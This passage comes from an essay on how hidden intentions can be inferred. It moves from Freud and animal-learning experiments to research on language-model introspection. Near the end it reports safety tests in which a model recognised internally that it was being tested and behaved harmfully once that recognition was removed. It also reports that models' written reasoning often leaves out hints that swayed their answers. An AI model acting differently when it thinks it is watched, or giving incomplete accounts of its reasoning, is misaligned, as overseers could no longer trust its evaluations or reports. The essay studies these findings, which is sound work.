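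Billon accepts that some of these patients deceive themselves, but he thinks the evidence adds little to ordinary observations of people like Mary. To infer an unconscious belief, we must assume that the patients are rational enough not to believe an open contradiction consciously, and brain damage may have taken that ability away. Also, if a patient can answer the confiding question by saying that his arm misbehaves, his knowledge of it seems to be conscious.

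Like Sartre, Billon thinks that nobody could intentionally repress a fear without being conscious of it, which is a difficulty for the idea of repression. He answers it by distinguishing between feeling a state and being able to use it in reasoning. Mary feels her fear of dying, perhaps as a vague unease or a tightness in her chest, and turns away from it on impulse. But she can't identify it as a fear of dying, so she can't report it or take it into account when she decides whether to see her doctor.

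Billon supports this with evidence about ordinary feelings. In one study, pregnant women, including those who had given birth before, tended to say they did not want an anaesthetic during labour and then change their minds once the pain began. If people find it so hard to use their knowledge of a pain they have already felt, it is plausible that they sometimes cannot name what they are feeling now.

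Billon's proposal fits fear, anger and craving, which people can feel without recognising them. It fits intentions less well, because intending to keep a letter back may not feel like anything. The control he describes is also impulsive, so his proposal would more easily explain why Mary avoids a conversation today than how someone could keep up a hidden plan for months.

### The distance to a lasting motive

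The man who misses the train to his brother's every spring is supposed to have an aim of his own that has lasted for years, that he would deny, and that he pursues by whatever means are available. No laboratory experiment has all of these features. The experimenter chooses the aim, which is usually trivial, and most effects last minutes or at most days. Learning the truth doesn't hurt the participants, so they have no reason to resist it. The experiments also rarely block one means to the supposed goal to see whether the person finds another.

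A half-hour laboratory effect is not evidence for a lifelong intention just because both are called "unconscious". This gap does not rule out lasting hidden motives, however. An experimenter could not ethically make a student resent his brother and then wait ten years, and a motive formed over a childhood may be stronger than one produced by a word puzzle.

Research on implicit motives concerns more lasting tendencies. David McClelland and his colleagues asked people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and scored the stories for themes such as achievement, power and closeness to others. They also asked people directly how much these things mattered to them. According to Kihlstrom, the two measures predict different kinds of behaviour, so a person may be drawn to power in a way they do not report. But a general attraction to power is a motive, not an intention. These studies also do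 not show that anyone has repressed this attraction, and given Hahn's results, it would be worth testing whether people could predict their own scores.

The postcard experiment included a student much like the man with the letter. He had agreed to post the cards and looked at them every day meaning to post one, but he kept forgetting, which annoyed him very much. He wondered whether the hypnotist had secretly told him not to post them, but found it hard to believe that a suggestion could last so long. Nobody had mentioned the postcards to him under hypnosis. If he had accepted his own theory, he would have sincerely attributed his forgetting to a hidden instruction that did not exist.

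## How to tell a goal from a tendency without asking the system

The student with the postcards could talk about his forgetting, even if he explained it wrongly. Leavy thought we need such talk to know what someone intends. He remarked that psychologists who study animals work with creatures whose intention or will "we can never know because animals do not tell stories". If he is right, nobody can find out what a rat is trying to do. The same should hold for a person's hidden intentions, because people cannot tell stories about intentions they do not know they have.

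Leavy did not draw that conclusion about his patients. He thought an analyst could detect their hidden intentions in what they said. If so, the patient's story is evidence from which somebody else works out the intention, and an animal's behaviour could be evidence in the same way. Leavy could answer that words narrow down an aim far better than actions do, and for very specific aims he would be right. It is hard to imagine an experiment showing that a dog wanted to outdo its brother because their mother had favoured him. But it is easier to find out whether the dog has a goal at all, and roughly what it is.

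### What a goal looks like from outside

Suppose a dog sees a bone on the far side of a fence. It pushes at the gate, digs when the gate holds, and runs round by the road when digging fails. It keeps trying until it has the bone. If the dog sees its owner take the bone indoors, it leaves the fence alone and scratches at the kitchen door. The dog tries different means to the same end, persists after failure, and drops an action that no longer leads to the outcome.

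Each of these signs is weak evidence on its own. A stream finds another way downhill if someone dams it, a fly may persist at a windowpane for an hour, and a dog may stop digging because it is tired. The signs are more convincing together, especially when the behaviour changes as we would expect if the system had the supposed goal.

Even then, an observer has to make assumptions about what the animal believes. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, says that we can infer what an animal wants from its behaviour only if we know what it thinks, and infer what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A dog that digs in the wrong place may want the bone and be mistaken about where it is, or it may just like digging. In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (1990), Bennett says that we cannot interpret single episodes, so we have to study how the animal responds to whole classes of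 situations.

*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) retells an anecdote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A man's dog scratched at the door as if it wanted to go out, and when he got up to open it, the dog jumped into his chair. The dog may have meant to deceive him, or it may have wanted to go out and changed its mind when a warm chair came free. To decide between these explanations, we would have to know whether the dog also scratches at the door when the chair is empty, or when someone is sitting in a chair it doesn't like.

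### Rats and food they no longer want

A hungry rat that gets a sugar pellet for pressing a lever will soon press it often. The rat might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or because the pellets have produced a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers pressing without any thought of food. Both explanations predict the same behaviour until the rat stops wanting the pellets.

Adams and Dickinson used this to separate the two in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. In one experiment the rats got the two foods on separate days, and in another the foods alternated within each session. The experimenters then gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the second food. Experimenters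 usually create such an aversion by injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which makes it ill after eating.

The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. If it had still delivered the now nauseating food, the food would have punished the pressing, and even a mindless habit would have faded. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later check confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The rats seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

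Later researchers have used two levers, each delivering a different food. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, three groups of rats ate their fill of one of the foods and then had five minutes with both levers, neither of which delivered food during the test. All three groups pressed less on the lever for the food they had just eaten, and the overall difference would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. Tiredness or a full stomach should have reduced pressing on both levers.

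After long training, rats may fail this test and go on pressing for food they no longer want. Dickinson argued that this happens because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less affects its food supply, not because of the amount of practice itself. He concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained.

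An animal can show both goal-directed and habitual behaviour in the same session. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats that had acquired an aversion to their food pressed the lever as much as rats that had not, but they went to the food tray less often. This suggests that the visits to the tray were directed at the food and the pressing was a habit, so the answer to whether a rat is pursuing the food depends on which behaviour we consider.

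Shea (2008) calls a strong and immediate response to this loss of value the signature of goal-directed decision-making. But Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the test can mislead in both directions. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order for sugar water. Half had to pull a chain and then press a lever. After a single session with sugar water, eight rats received lithium chloride at once and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The two groups had performed almost equally during that session, at 5.8 and 5.5 responses a minute for the first action and 6.9 and 6.5 for the second.

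The next day, with no sugar water available, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often. In a further experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after training, and half tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats performed the first action less.

Balleine and colleagues infer that two processes control the rat's actions. The action closest to the reward depends partly on learned associations with the sugar, which illness can weaken directly. The earlier action depends on how good the rat has found the sugar to be, and the rat must taste it again to learn that its value has changed. Until then, it keeps working for sugar it would now find disgusting. An animal may therefore respond less without having pursued the outcome as a goal, or keep responding without acting from habit. In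 other experiments, Robert Rescorla had found that rats pressed less even without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues point out that his rats could reach the food tray without first pushing open a panel, so pressing was the last action before the reward.

Something similar might happen to the man who keeps missing the train to his brother's. Suppose the brother becomes much kinder and the man still misses trains. This doesn't show that he was never avoiding his brother, since he may have to spend an afternoon with him before the visit stops being something to avoid.

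These experiments refute Leavy's claim if he meant that we can know nothing about what an animal is trying to get. They show that some rats press a lever to get a particular food and others press it out of habit. But this isn't enough to establish that the rats have intentions, because a rat can want the food and expect to get it by pressing without having settled on a plan.

### The intentional stance

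Dennett proposed a more general answer, called the intentional stance. As Ward summarises it, we may treat something as having beliefs and goals if this helps us explain or predict what it does. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will protect its queen without knowing anything about its program. The same approach works for a rat or a neighbour, and in each case we can use it without asking for an explanation.

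Critics object that this makes goals too easy to attribute. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as it would if it wanted to stop the water. Whatever a thing does, we can say that its goal is to do exactly that. Dennett's defenders can reply that we learn nothing by attributing such a goal to the rock, because we can already predict from its size and the width of the pipe that the water will stop.

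This reply gives the wife of the man who misses trains a useful standard. Her theory that he is unconsciously avoiding his brother is useful if it lets her predict, for example, that he will be punctual when his brother is abroad, but if she invokes it only after each missed train, she is merely redescribing what happened. However, the theory's usefulness also depends on what else the observer knows. Someone who understood every process in the man's brain might predict his muddles without mentioning his brother, and it would be odd if whether the man had a goal depended on how much someone else knew about his brain.

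In 2018, Laurent Orseau and colleagues tried to make the stance more exact. Roughly, they counted a system as an agent if its behaviour could be described more briefly in terms of a goal. This approach looks only at what a system actually does, so the rock is still a problem. It also helps little when the system makes a single choice between two options, since the description is already as short as it can be.

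### What would happen if the action worked differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes both criticisms of Orseau and suggests looking at what a system would do if the world were different. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. The rock would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

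The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. It gets the cheese 70 percent of the time if it chooses right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30 percent of the time if it chooses left.

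Now suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left. A mouse that is after the cheese will switch to choosing left once it has had enough trials to notice. The experimenter can instead leave the cheese alone and change the ice so that the mouse usually slides the opposite way from the one it chose. A mouse that is after the cheese should then choose left to end up on the right. A mouse that merely had a habit of turning right would turn right in every version.

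The method can also separate an end from a means. To test whether the man wants to avoid his brother or only dislikes the train, we could arrange for the train to take him somewhere else, or for his brother to be at the man's front door. If he catches the train when it no longer leads to his brother, then missing it was only a means of avoiding him. In the formal version, the experimenter cuts the link between a possible means and everything that follows from it, then checks whether the system still responds to changes in that means.

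A system's failure to adapt to a change is evidence that it lacks the goal only if it could learn of the change. The mouse can have as many trials as it needs to learn, and we can usually just tell people. Hidden intentions are harder to test. If we tell the man that his brother will be abroad and he still misses the train, he may never have been avoiding his brother. Or perhaps whatever makes him miss trains does not respond to what he consciously learns, in which case it is more like a mechanism than an intention of his.

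### Functions and the process that produced them

By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it does not adapt if someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say the same of programs trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program to earn more reward. If training stops and the program's policy no longer changes, it will generally carry on as before when its actions begin to have different effects. Retraining it in the new conditions would produce a different policy.

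Checking whether behavior changes when its outcome loses value helps to distinguish a function from a goal that the system represents. A thing gets its function from its history, which can include design, natural selection or training. On theories like Millikan's, that history may be enough to give its states content, but it does not make its behavior flexible. A rat that presses a lever out of habit does so because pressing brought food during training. If the food becomes worthless, the rat keeps pressing until new experience changes the habit. A rat that is pressing for the food represents the outcome in some way, so it can adjust without retraining.

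The distinction is not always sharp. Training in many changing environments could produce a program that checks the effects of its actions and adjusts without further training. Ward therefore treats agency as a matter of degree, and is more inclined to attribute it to a system that adapts robustly in many environments to pursue coherent goals.

Looking at the process can also reveal aims that nobody intended. Some designers wanted a system that recommends articles without any incentive to change its readers' opinions, so they proposed that it aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the reader instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that this may fail if the designers built the model from data on earlier readers whose opinions had already changed in response to recommendations. In that case, if people's opinions responded differently to what they read, the model would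 be different, and so would the recommendations. The system would therefore be adapting to its influence on opinions, even though its designers sincerely said it had no such aim.

However, the tests do not always show how many agents there are. In a common form of reinforcement learning, one part, the critic, estimates the reward for each action, and another, the actor, follows the critic's advice. A detailed description counts two agents, because the actor aims only to follow the advice and the critic aims to make its estimates match the real rewards. A coarser description counts one agent that aims for reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. Their method is also limited because it treats a person and a robot that share a single aim as one agent. The method alone therefore cannot settle whether a hidden aim belongs to a person or to some part of that person.

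The same approach can reveal that an organisation has an aim none of its members would avow. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can reach a judgement that its members individually reject. Suppose three directors agree that their factory should move only if it is losing money, another town is cheaper and the staff could find other work. Each director doubts a different condition, so all three oppose moving. But if they vote on each condition separately, each passes two to one, and the company adopts the move as its policy. The aim isn't repressed, since the minutes record it openly. If the company looks for a second site when the first falls through, it behaves as though moving is its goal, even though no director personally wants to move.

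### Giving goal-directedness a number

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) quantify Dennett's idea by measuring how much better we can predict a system's choices if we assume it has a certain goal than if we assume it chooses at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

To calculate it for a mouse that can see where the cheese is, we first give each outcome a value, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A mouse with this goal might be good or bad at achieving it, so we build a model of its behaviour for every level of success it could have. Each model is as random as it can be while still reaching that level of success, which keeps it from assuming anything else about the mouse. We then take the model that best predicts what the mouse actually does and compare it with random guessing:

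MEG = max over models *m* of the average of Σ [ log *m*(choice | situation) − log(1/*n*) ]

Here *n* is the number of options at each decision, the sum covers all the decisions, and the average is over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the result is measured in nats.

Suppose the mouse makes a single choice between left and right, and goes towards the cheese 90 percent of the time. The best model predicts this with 90 percent probability. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1, or about −0.325, while random guessing scores ln 0.5, or about −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0. In the paper's example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores only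 0.19, so the score rises steeply as the mouse approaches perfect reliability.

These numbers measure evidence. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 90 percent of the time is about 40 times more likely to do so in nine out of ten trials than a mouse that moves at random.

A mouse that goes towards the cheese only 10 percent of the time also scores 0.37, because the measure ignores whether the system does better or worse than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Similarly, if we treat posting the letter as the goal, the man who has walked past the postbox for three weeks without posting it scores as high as someone who posts every letter promptly. The score is right in that he clearly isn't choosing at random each time. But a high score is evidence only against chance. It doesn't rule out a habit or a mechanism, since someone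 who never thinks about letters would walk past just as reliably.

The measure does deal well with goals that are too easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a simulated agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. The agent's score for reaching the target fell as they enlarged it from one square to a longer strip. Many ways of moving would have reached the larger target, so reaching it was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. When they had a computer search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the target. The falling score is a useful warning for anyone who explains a patient's behaviour by a wish to avoid discomfort, because nearly everything people do would satisfy that wish.

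The score also depends on what the investigator chooses to measure. Anything that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the goal of performing its own actions, so the investigator has to look at effects beyond those actions. If she leaves out the effect that is the system's goal, the score may be misleadingly low. If a system can influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, it scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. For example, if missing the train is the man's only way of avoiding his brother, his score for missing trains will be at least as high as his score for avoiding his brother. Watching him longer in the same circumstances will not show which of the two is his goal.

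MacDermott and colleagues note that their score describes how a system behaves in the observed conditions, and it might be different in others. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues could help distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far. A rat that presses a lever out of habit could score as high as one that presses it because it wants the food, until the experimenter makes the food disgusting.

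### Wanting cheese or being bad at avoiding it

Even unlimited experiments of this kind would leave a gap. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide the explanation of behaviour into a set of aims and a "planner", which is whatever turns the aims into actions. Consider two explanations of a mouse that always goes to the cheese:

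- It wants the cheese, and always picks the best way of getting what it wants.
- It wants to avoid the cheese, and always picks the worst way of getting what it wants.

A goal of reaching the cheese and a tendency to move towards it predict the same behaviour in every maze. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse will follow it, so it passes Kenton and colleagues' test either way. More generally, Armstrong and Mindermann show that any behaviour is compatible with any aims, because some possible planner would produce that behaviour whatever the aims were.

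The second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first, because it only reverses both the aims and the method. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove, given some reasonable assumptions about how to measure simplicity, that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the creature has no preferences and just acts as it does. In another, it performs each action because it values that action for its own sake. These explanations are simple because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any full explanation has to contain.

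A sensible explanation of a person's behavior has to include a lot of detail, such as how much irrelevant numbers influence what the person will pay for something, and why the influence is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an explanation is therefore unlikely to be among the simplest, although they do not prove this.

The result is also a problem for Leavy, because telling a story is itself an action. Someone who hated cheese and always chose the worst means to his ends would say he loved it if saying so got him more cheese. We can learn what people want from what they say only if we assume that they are mostly sincere and reasonably good at expressing themselves. If we may assume this about people who talk, we need a reason not to make similar assumptions about animals.

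Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions", because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which aims are likely. They think people must share many of them, since we often agree about when someone is being irrational. One such assumption, which bears directly on Freud, is that people who fail at something they could have achieved did not necessarily want to fail. An analyst who treats a patient's repeated failure as a hidden success assumes that she is competently pursuing an unconscious aim. A sceptic assumes that she is pursuing a conscious aim badly, and her behaviour alone may fit either assumption.

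Evolution does not settle the matter either. Natural selection acts on what creatures do, so it need not eliminate those that always defeat their own wishes. A mouse that hated food but always failed to avoid it would eat as well as any other mouse.

Evidence from inside the system can help more. If something in a mouse's brain represents the cheese before the mouse moves, and changing that representation changes which way the mouse goes, we have a reason to think the mouse is not just acting from habit. We might also find out whether its brain compares several routes. But to call one of these brain signals "wanting", we still have to assume that animals normally approach what they want. This very reasonable assumption rules out the possibility that the mouse hates cheese and approaches it anyway.

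*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines evidence from behaviour with evidence from inside the network. It changes the environment in controlled ways and gives the systems tasks with several goals. It also uses probes, tools meant to read information from a network's internal activity, to look for the system's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for the next few steps. This makes it possible to check whether the system's behaviour makes sense given those beliefs, which is the other half of Bennett's problem.

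*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal probes can measure goal-directedness objectively. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this insofar as an investigator always has to assume something. But two investigators who agree on the assumptions can still be wrong about the answer, because test results, such as whether a rat stops pressing a lever when its food becomes disgusting, don't depend on the observer.

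### Blocking one of the mother's symptoms

Freud's nursing mother had too little milk with her first child but vomited with her second. Someone who believes in her counter-will could say that she was reaching the same end by different means, though if she was set on not feeding, she had no obvious reason to change her method. The dog at the fence changed its method because the first one failed, whereas the mother's first symptoms had worked, since the family hired a wet nurse.

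The persistence of the vomiting is better evidence for the counter-will, because the vomiting returned only hours after she had fed the baby successfully. But it returned when a large meal arrived, which one would also expect if the sight of the food had revived her fear.

Blocking one symptom and leaving the others alone would have been more informative. Suppose a drug had stopped her vomiting without calming her. If she was set on not feeding the child, we would expect some other obstacle to appear or get worse. Her milk might fail, or she might become convinced that the baby was too weak to suck. If she was afraid of failing, we would expect her other symptoms to stay much the same, or to ease as she began to keep her meals down. Fear can produce new symptoms too, so we would need to check whether they interfered with feeding. A headache that left her able to nurse would be poor evidence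 of a hidden aim.

Her family could also have changed what the symptoms achieved. Suppose they had told her truthfully that no wet nurse was available and that she would have to feed the baby however ill she was. Vomiting would no longer have excused her from feeding. If it had served a hidden aim, it should have faded or been replaced by something more effective, provided the news had reached whatever was producing it. If fear of failing had caused it instead, she would probably have vomited more, since more now depended on her.

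Freud's treatment could not separate these possibilities because he contradicted all her fears at once. If he had reassured her only about her stomach, he could have seen whether her milk failed instead.

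## What language models can report about their own states

Leavy thought we could never know what an animal intends because animals do not tell stories. A language model will tell a story about itself whenever someone asks. It is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on a huge collection of mostly human writing, then train it further to answer in the character of a helpful assistant. To choose each word, the program passes lists of numbers, called activations, through a series of stages, called layers. These activations are the internal states that a model may or may not be able to report. The human writing it was trained on is full of people describing their moods, doubts and reasons, so a model can produce a convincing account of an inner life by imitating them, whatever its activations are.

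### When a self-report counts as introspective

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose that a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. They apply this condition to two examples from Google's Gemini models.

In the first, they asked Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. Comșa and Shanahan accept that some of the steps might loosely correspond to something in the model. For example, the rhymes in the opening lines did influence the later ones. But they think by far the most likely explanation is that Gemini was imitating how human writers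 talk about their work, so the report does not meet the condition.

The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. The model cannot look up this setting, and people have no equivalent, so it has no human descriptions to copy. When asked directly, Gemini usually denied having a temperature, and sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. It did better when asked to write a sentence about elephants first and then judge the setting from that sentence. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the setting influenced the sentence, which then influenced the answer. They did not measure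 how often such answers are right.

Anyone who read the two sentences could have made the same judgement. Gemini is like the speaker who infers her anger from the doors she slams, so the temperature example does not show self-access. Comșa and Shanahan would not see this as a problem, because they follow philosophers who think people know their own minds in much the same way as they know other people's. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2025, under which a self-report should count only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with no more computation.

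### Habits that a model can describe

Betley and colleagues (2025) gave models further training on examples of a particular habit, such as choosing the riskier of two lotteries. The examples did not describe the choices as risky. When the researchers later asked the models how they approached such decisions, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. This is hard to explain as imitation of human writing alone, since the models had not described themselves this way before the extra training.

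*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a more exact version by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained two OpenAI models to make decisions using randomly generated weights, as if a flat buyer cared exactly twice as much about light as about price. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. But as Singh and colleagues point out, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been drawing on stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as they made it. A man can similarly know that he is a nervous driver while sitting calmly at home. These experiments are therefore evidence that models can report their lasting tendencies, but they do not show that a model can detect what is happening in it at the moment.

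Researchers also disagree about whether a model knows itself better than other models could know it. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same behaviour, although Comșa and Shanahan note that the effect was small and held only for short tasks. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues asked models questions such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues argue that a model predicts other models better the more they resemble it, and that it resembles itself most. Lindsey thinks that models do predict themselves better than they predict others,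 because each has privileged access to the abstractions it has learned, but that this does not show they are aware of their own processing.

The result on grammar is evidence against language models having privileged access to one kind of knowledge. People would not do very well on a comparable test either. English speakers can tell that "singer" has no hard "g", but few could state the rule they are using.

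### Planting a concept in the activations

Lindsey tested whether a language model has access to its own momentary states by changing them. Lindsey recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words to find the pattern for "bread". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

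A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injected thought, named the right concept, and reported the injection before writing the word for that concept. Without the last requirement, the model could have inferred the concept from its own output, as Gemini did with its temperature. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the models in public use falsely reported one. Injecting the same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the injections were not simply making it more agreeable.

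Most trials failed, and the success rate fell much further without the explanation. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injected concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting any thought, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly influenced what the model wrote, but the model did not report it, much as a patient might tell an analyst that he never thinks about his father and then call the analyst "Dad".

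In the successful trials, the models often added that the thought felt artificial or intrusive. Lindsey could verify only that the models had detected an injection and named the concept, and suspects the rest may be embellishment. Neither this experiment nor any other test of self-report provides evidence about whether a model feels anything, because they all compare a report with activations or behaviour.

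Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intentions. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and answered "bread" on its behalf. When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its activations while it was processing the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept only after the reply did not have this effect.

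The model's answer therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, so it seems to have some access to something like a plan. This plan concerns only the next word and does not determine what the model will do later. The experiment also shows that such access can easily mislead, because the model claimed to have chosen a word it hadn't, much as people in the photograph experiments defended faces they had rejected.

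### Whether models detect a thought or only something odd

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how an open model, Gemma3-27B, detects injections. Some of Gemma's internal features promote the answer "No". An injection activates features in earlier layers that suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes". Largely separate mechanisms in later layers name the injected concept. Naming the concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because it is unsurprising that a model can produce the word "bread" after "bread" is added to a late layer.

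The ability to detect an injection depends on the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about as often in trials without one (42.3 percent) as in trials with one. In another model, false alarms almost disappeared after its developers trained it to prefer better answers to worse ones.

But the same training also seems to hide some of the ability. Developers often train models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. A model that answers "No" may therefore have registered the injection without reporting it. The model learned this denial from its developers, and nothing suggests that it has a motive for it, so the denial is not repression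 in Freud's sense.

The prompt also affects accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a Llama model's accuracy at such a task fell from 75.2 to 37.9 percent when it was given a document with information about introspection, while one of the Qwen models did better with the document. This makes the ability hard to measure with a single number.

Singh and colleagues doubt that the models are specifically detecting injections. In Lindsey's test, the model's state was unusual only on the trials with an injection, so a model that could tell only that something was odd would have given the same answers. The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but left its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern of results, also frequently reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the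 researchers added an option to say that the prompt was responsible, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nobody had intervened.

They could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models. They also point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold. Such a rule would often be right without monitoring the model's thoughts.

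The mistakes in the new trials concern where the unusual state came from. Freud's hypnotised man was aware of his impulse even though he did not know that a doctor had put it there. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread may be in an unusual state too, so its report might be partly true. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its own states without knowing their source. Their results are better evidence that models can't detect the source of a state than that they can't detect the state itself. Even so, "something is odd" is a very limited report, and the model may name the concept through a separate, more ordinary process.

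### Explanations that do not match the mechanism

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal route estimates the sum, while another computes its last digit, 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

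This explanation is false as a report of what happened in the model, and the model very likely took it from human explanations of arithmetic. But someone who asks how you got an answer often wants to know why it is right, and the schoolbook method shows that. People are in a similar position. A cashier who sees at once that two prices come to 95 pence cannot report what her brain did, and might describe carrying the 1 if a child asked her. The arithmetic example shows that the model lacks access to one of its processes, but it is weaker evidence about states such as beliefs or goals, which people can often report even when they cannot say what produced them.

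Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text does not always reveal what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 percent.

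The reasoning text is therefore an incomplete record of why the model answered as it did. The result bears on what models report without being asked. It does not show whether the model could have reported the hint, because nobody asked it whether it had used one.

### States that change behaviour without appearing in the text

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated how a pattern of activations affects the model's chance of producing that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. This let them list the words a model was disposed to produce at any moment, even if it never wrote them. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers. But "halfway" and "done" appeared on the list as it counted, although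 neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The patterns associated with these words make up only a small part of the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter summary, adds that Claude can report what these patterns represent when asked what it is thinking about, but is less able to report the rest of its activity. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the patterns for their connection with words. The more important finding is that the model also reasons from them. In people, reporting a state and reasoning from it can occur separately.

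In some safety tests, researchers found from words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had internally represented the situation as a test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved in harmful ways that it otherwise had not. The representations had evidently influenced its behaviour, even when its output did not mention them.

This is better evidence of an unreported state affecting behavior than most of the experiments on people provide, because the researchers could remove the state and see what changed. But the state resembles a belief about the situation more than an intention. It may also have been accessible to the model. Models are best able to report representations of this kind, so the model might have answered correctly if someone had asked whether it thought it was in a test. In that case, its suspicion was more like an ordinary belief that a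 person has had no reason to mention than a repressed wish.

Another experiment is relevant to MacIntyre's condition that an intention must be capable of being avowed. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations of words such as "honest" largely undid the improvement. This connects what the model would have said with what it did, and is some evidence that a model's statement can come from the same state that guides its conduct, as an avowal should. However, the researchers had trained the model to give those answers, and the result does not show that it had decided anything.

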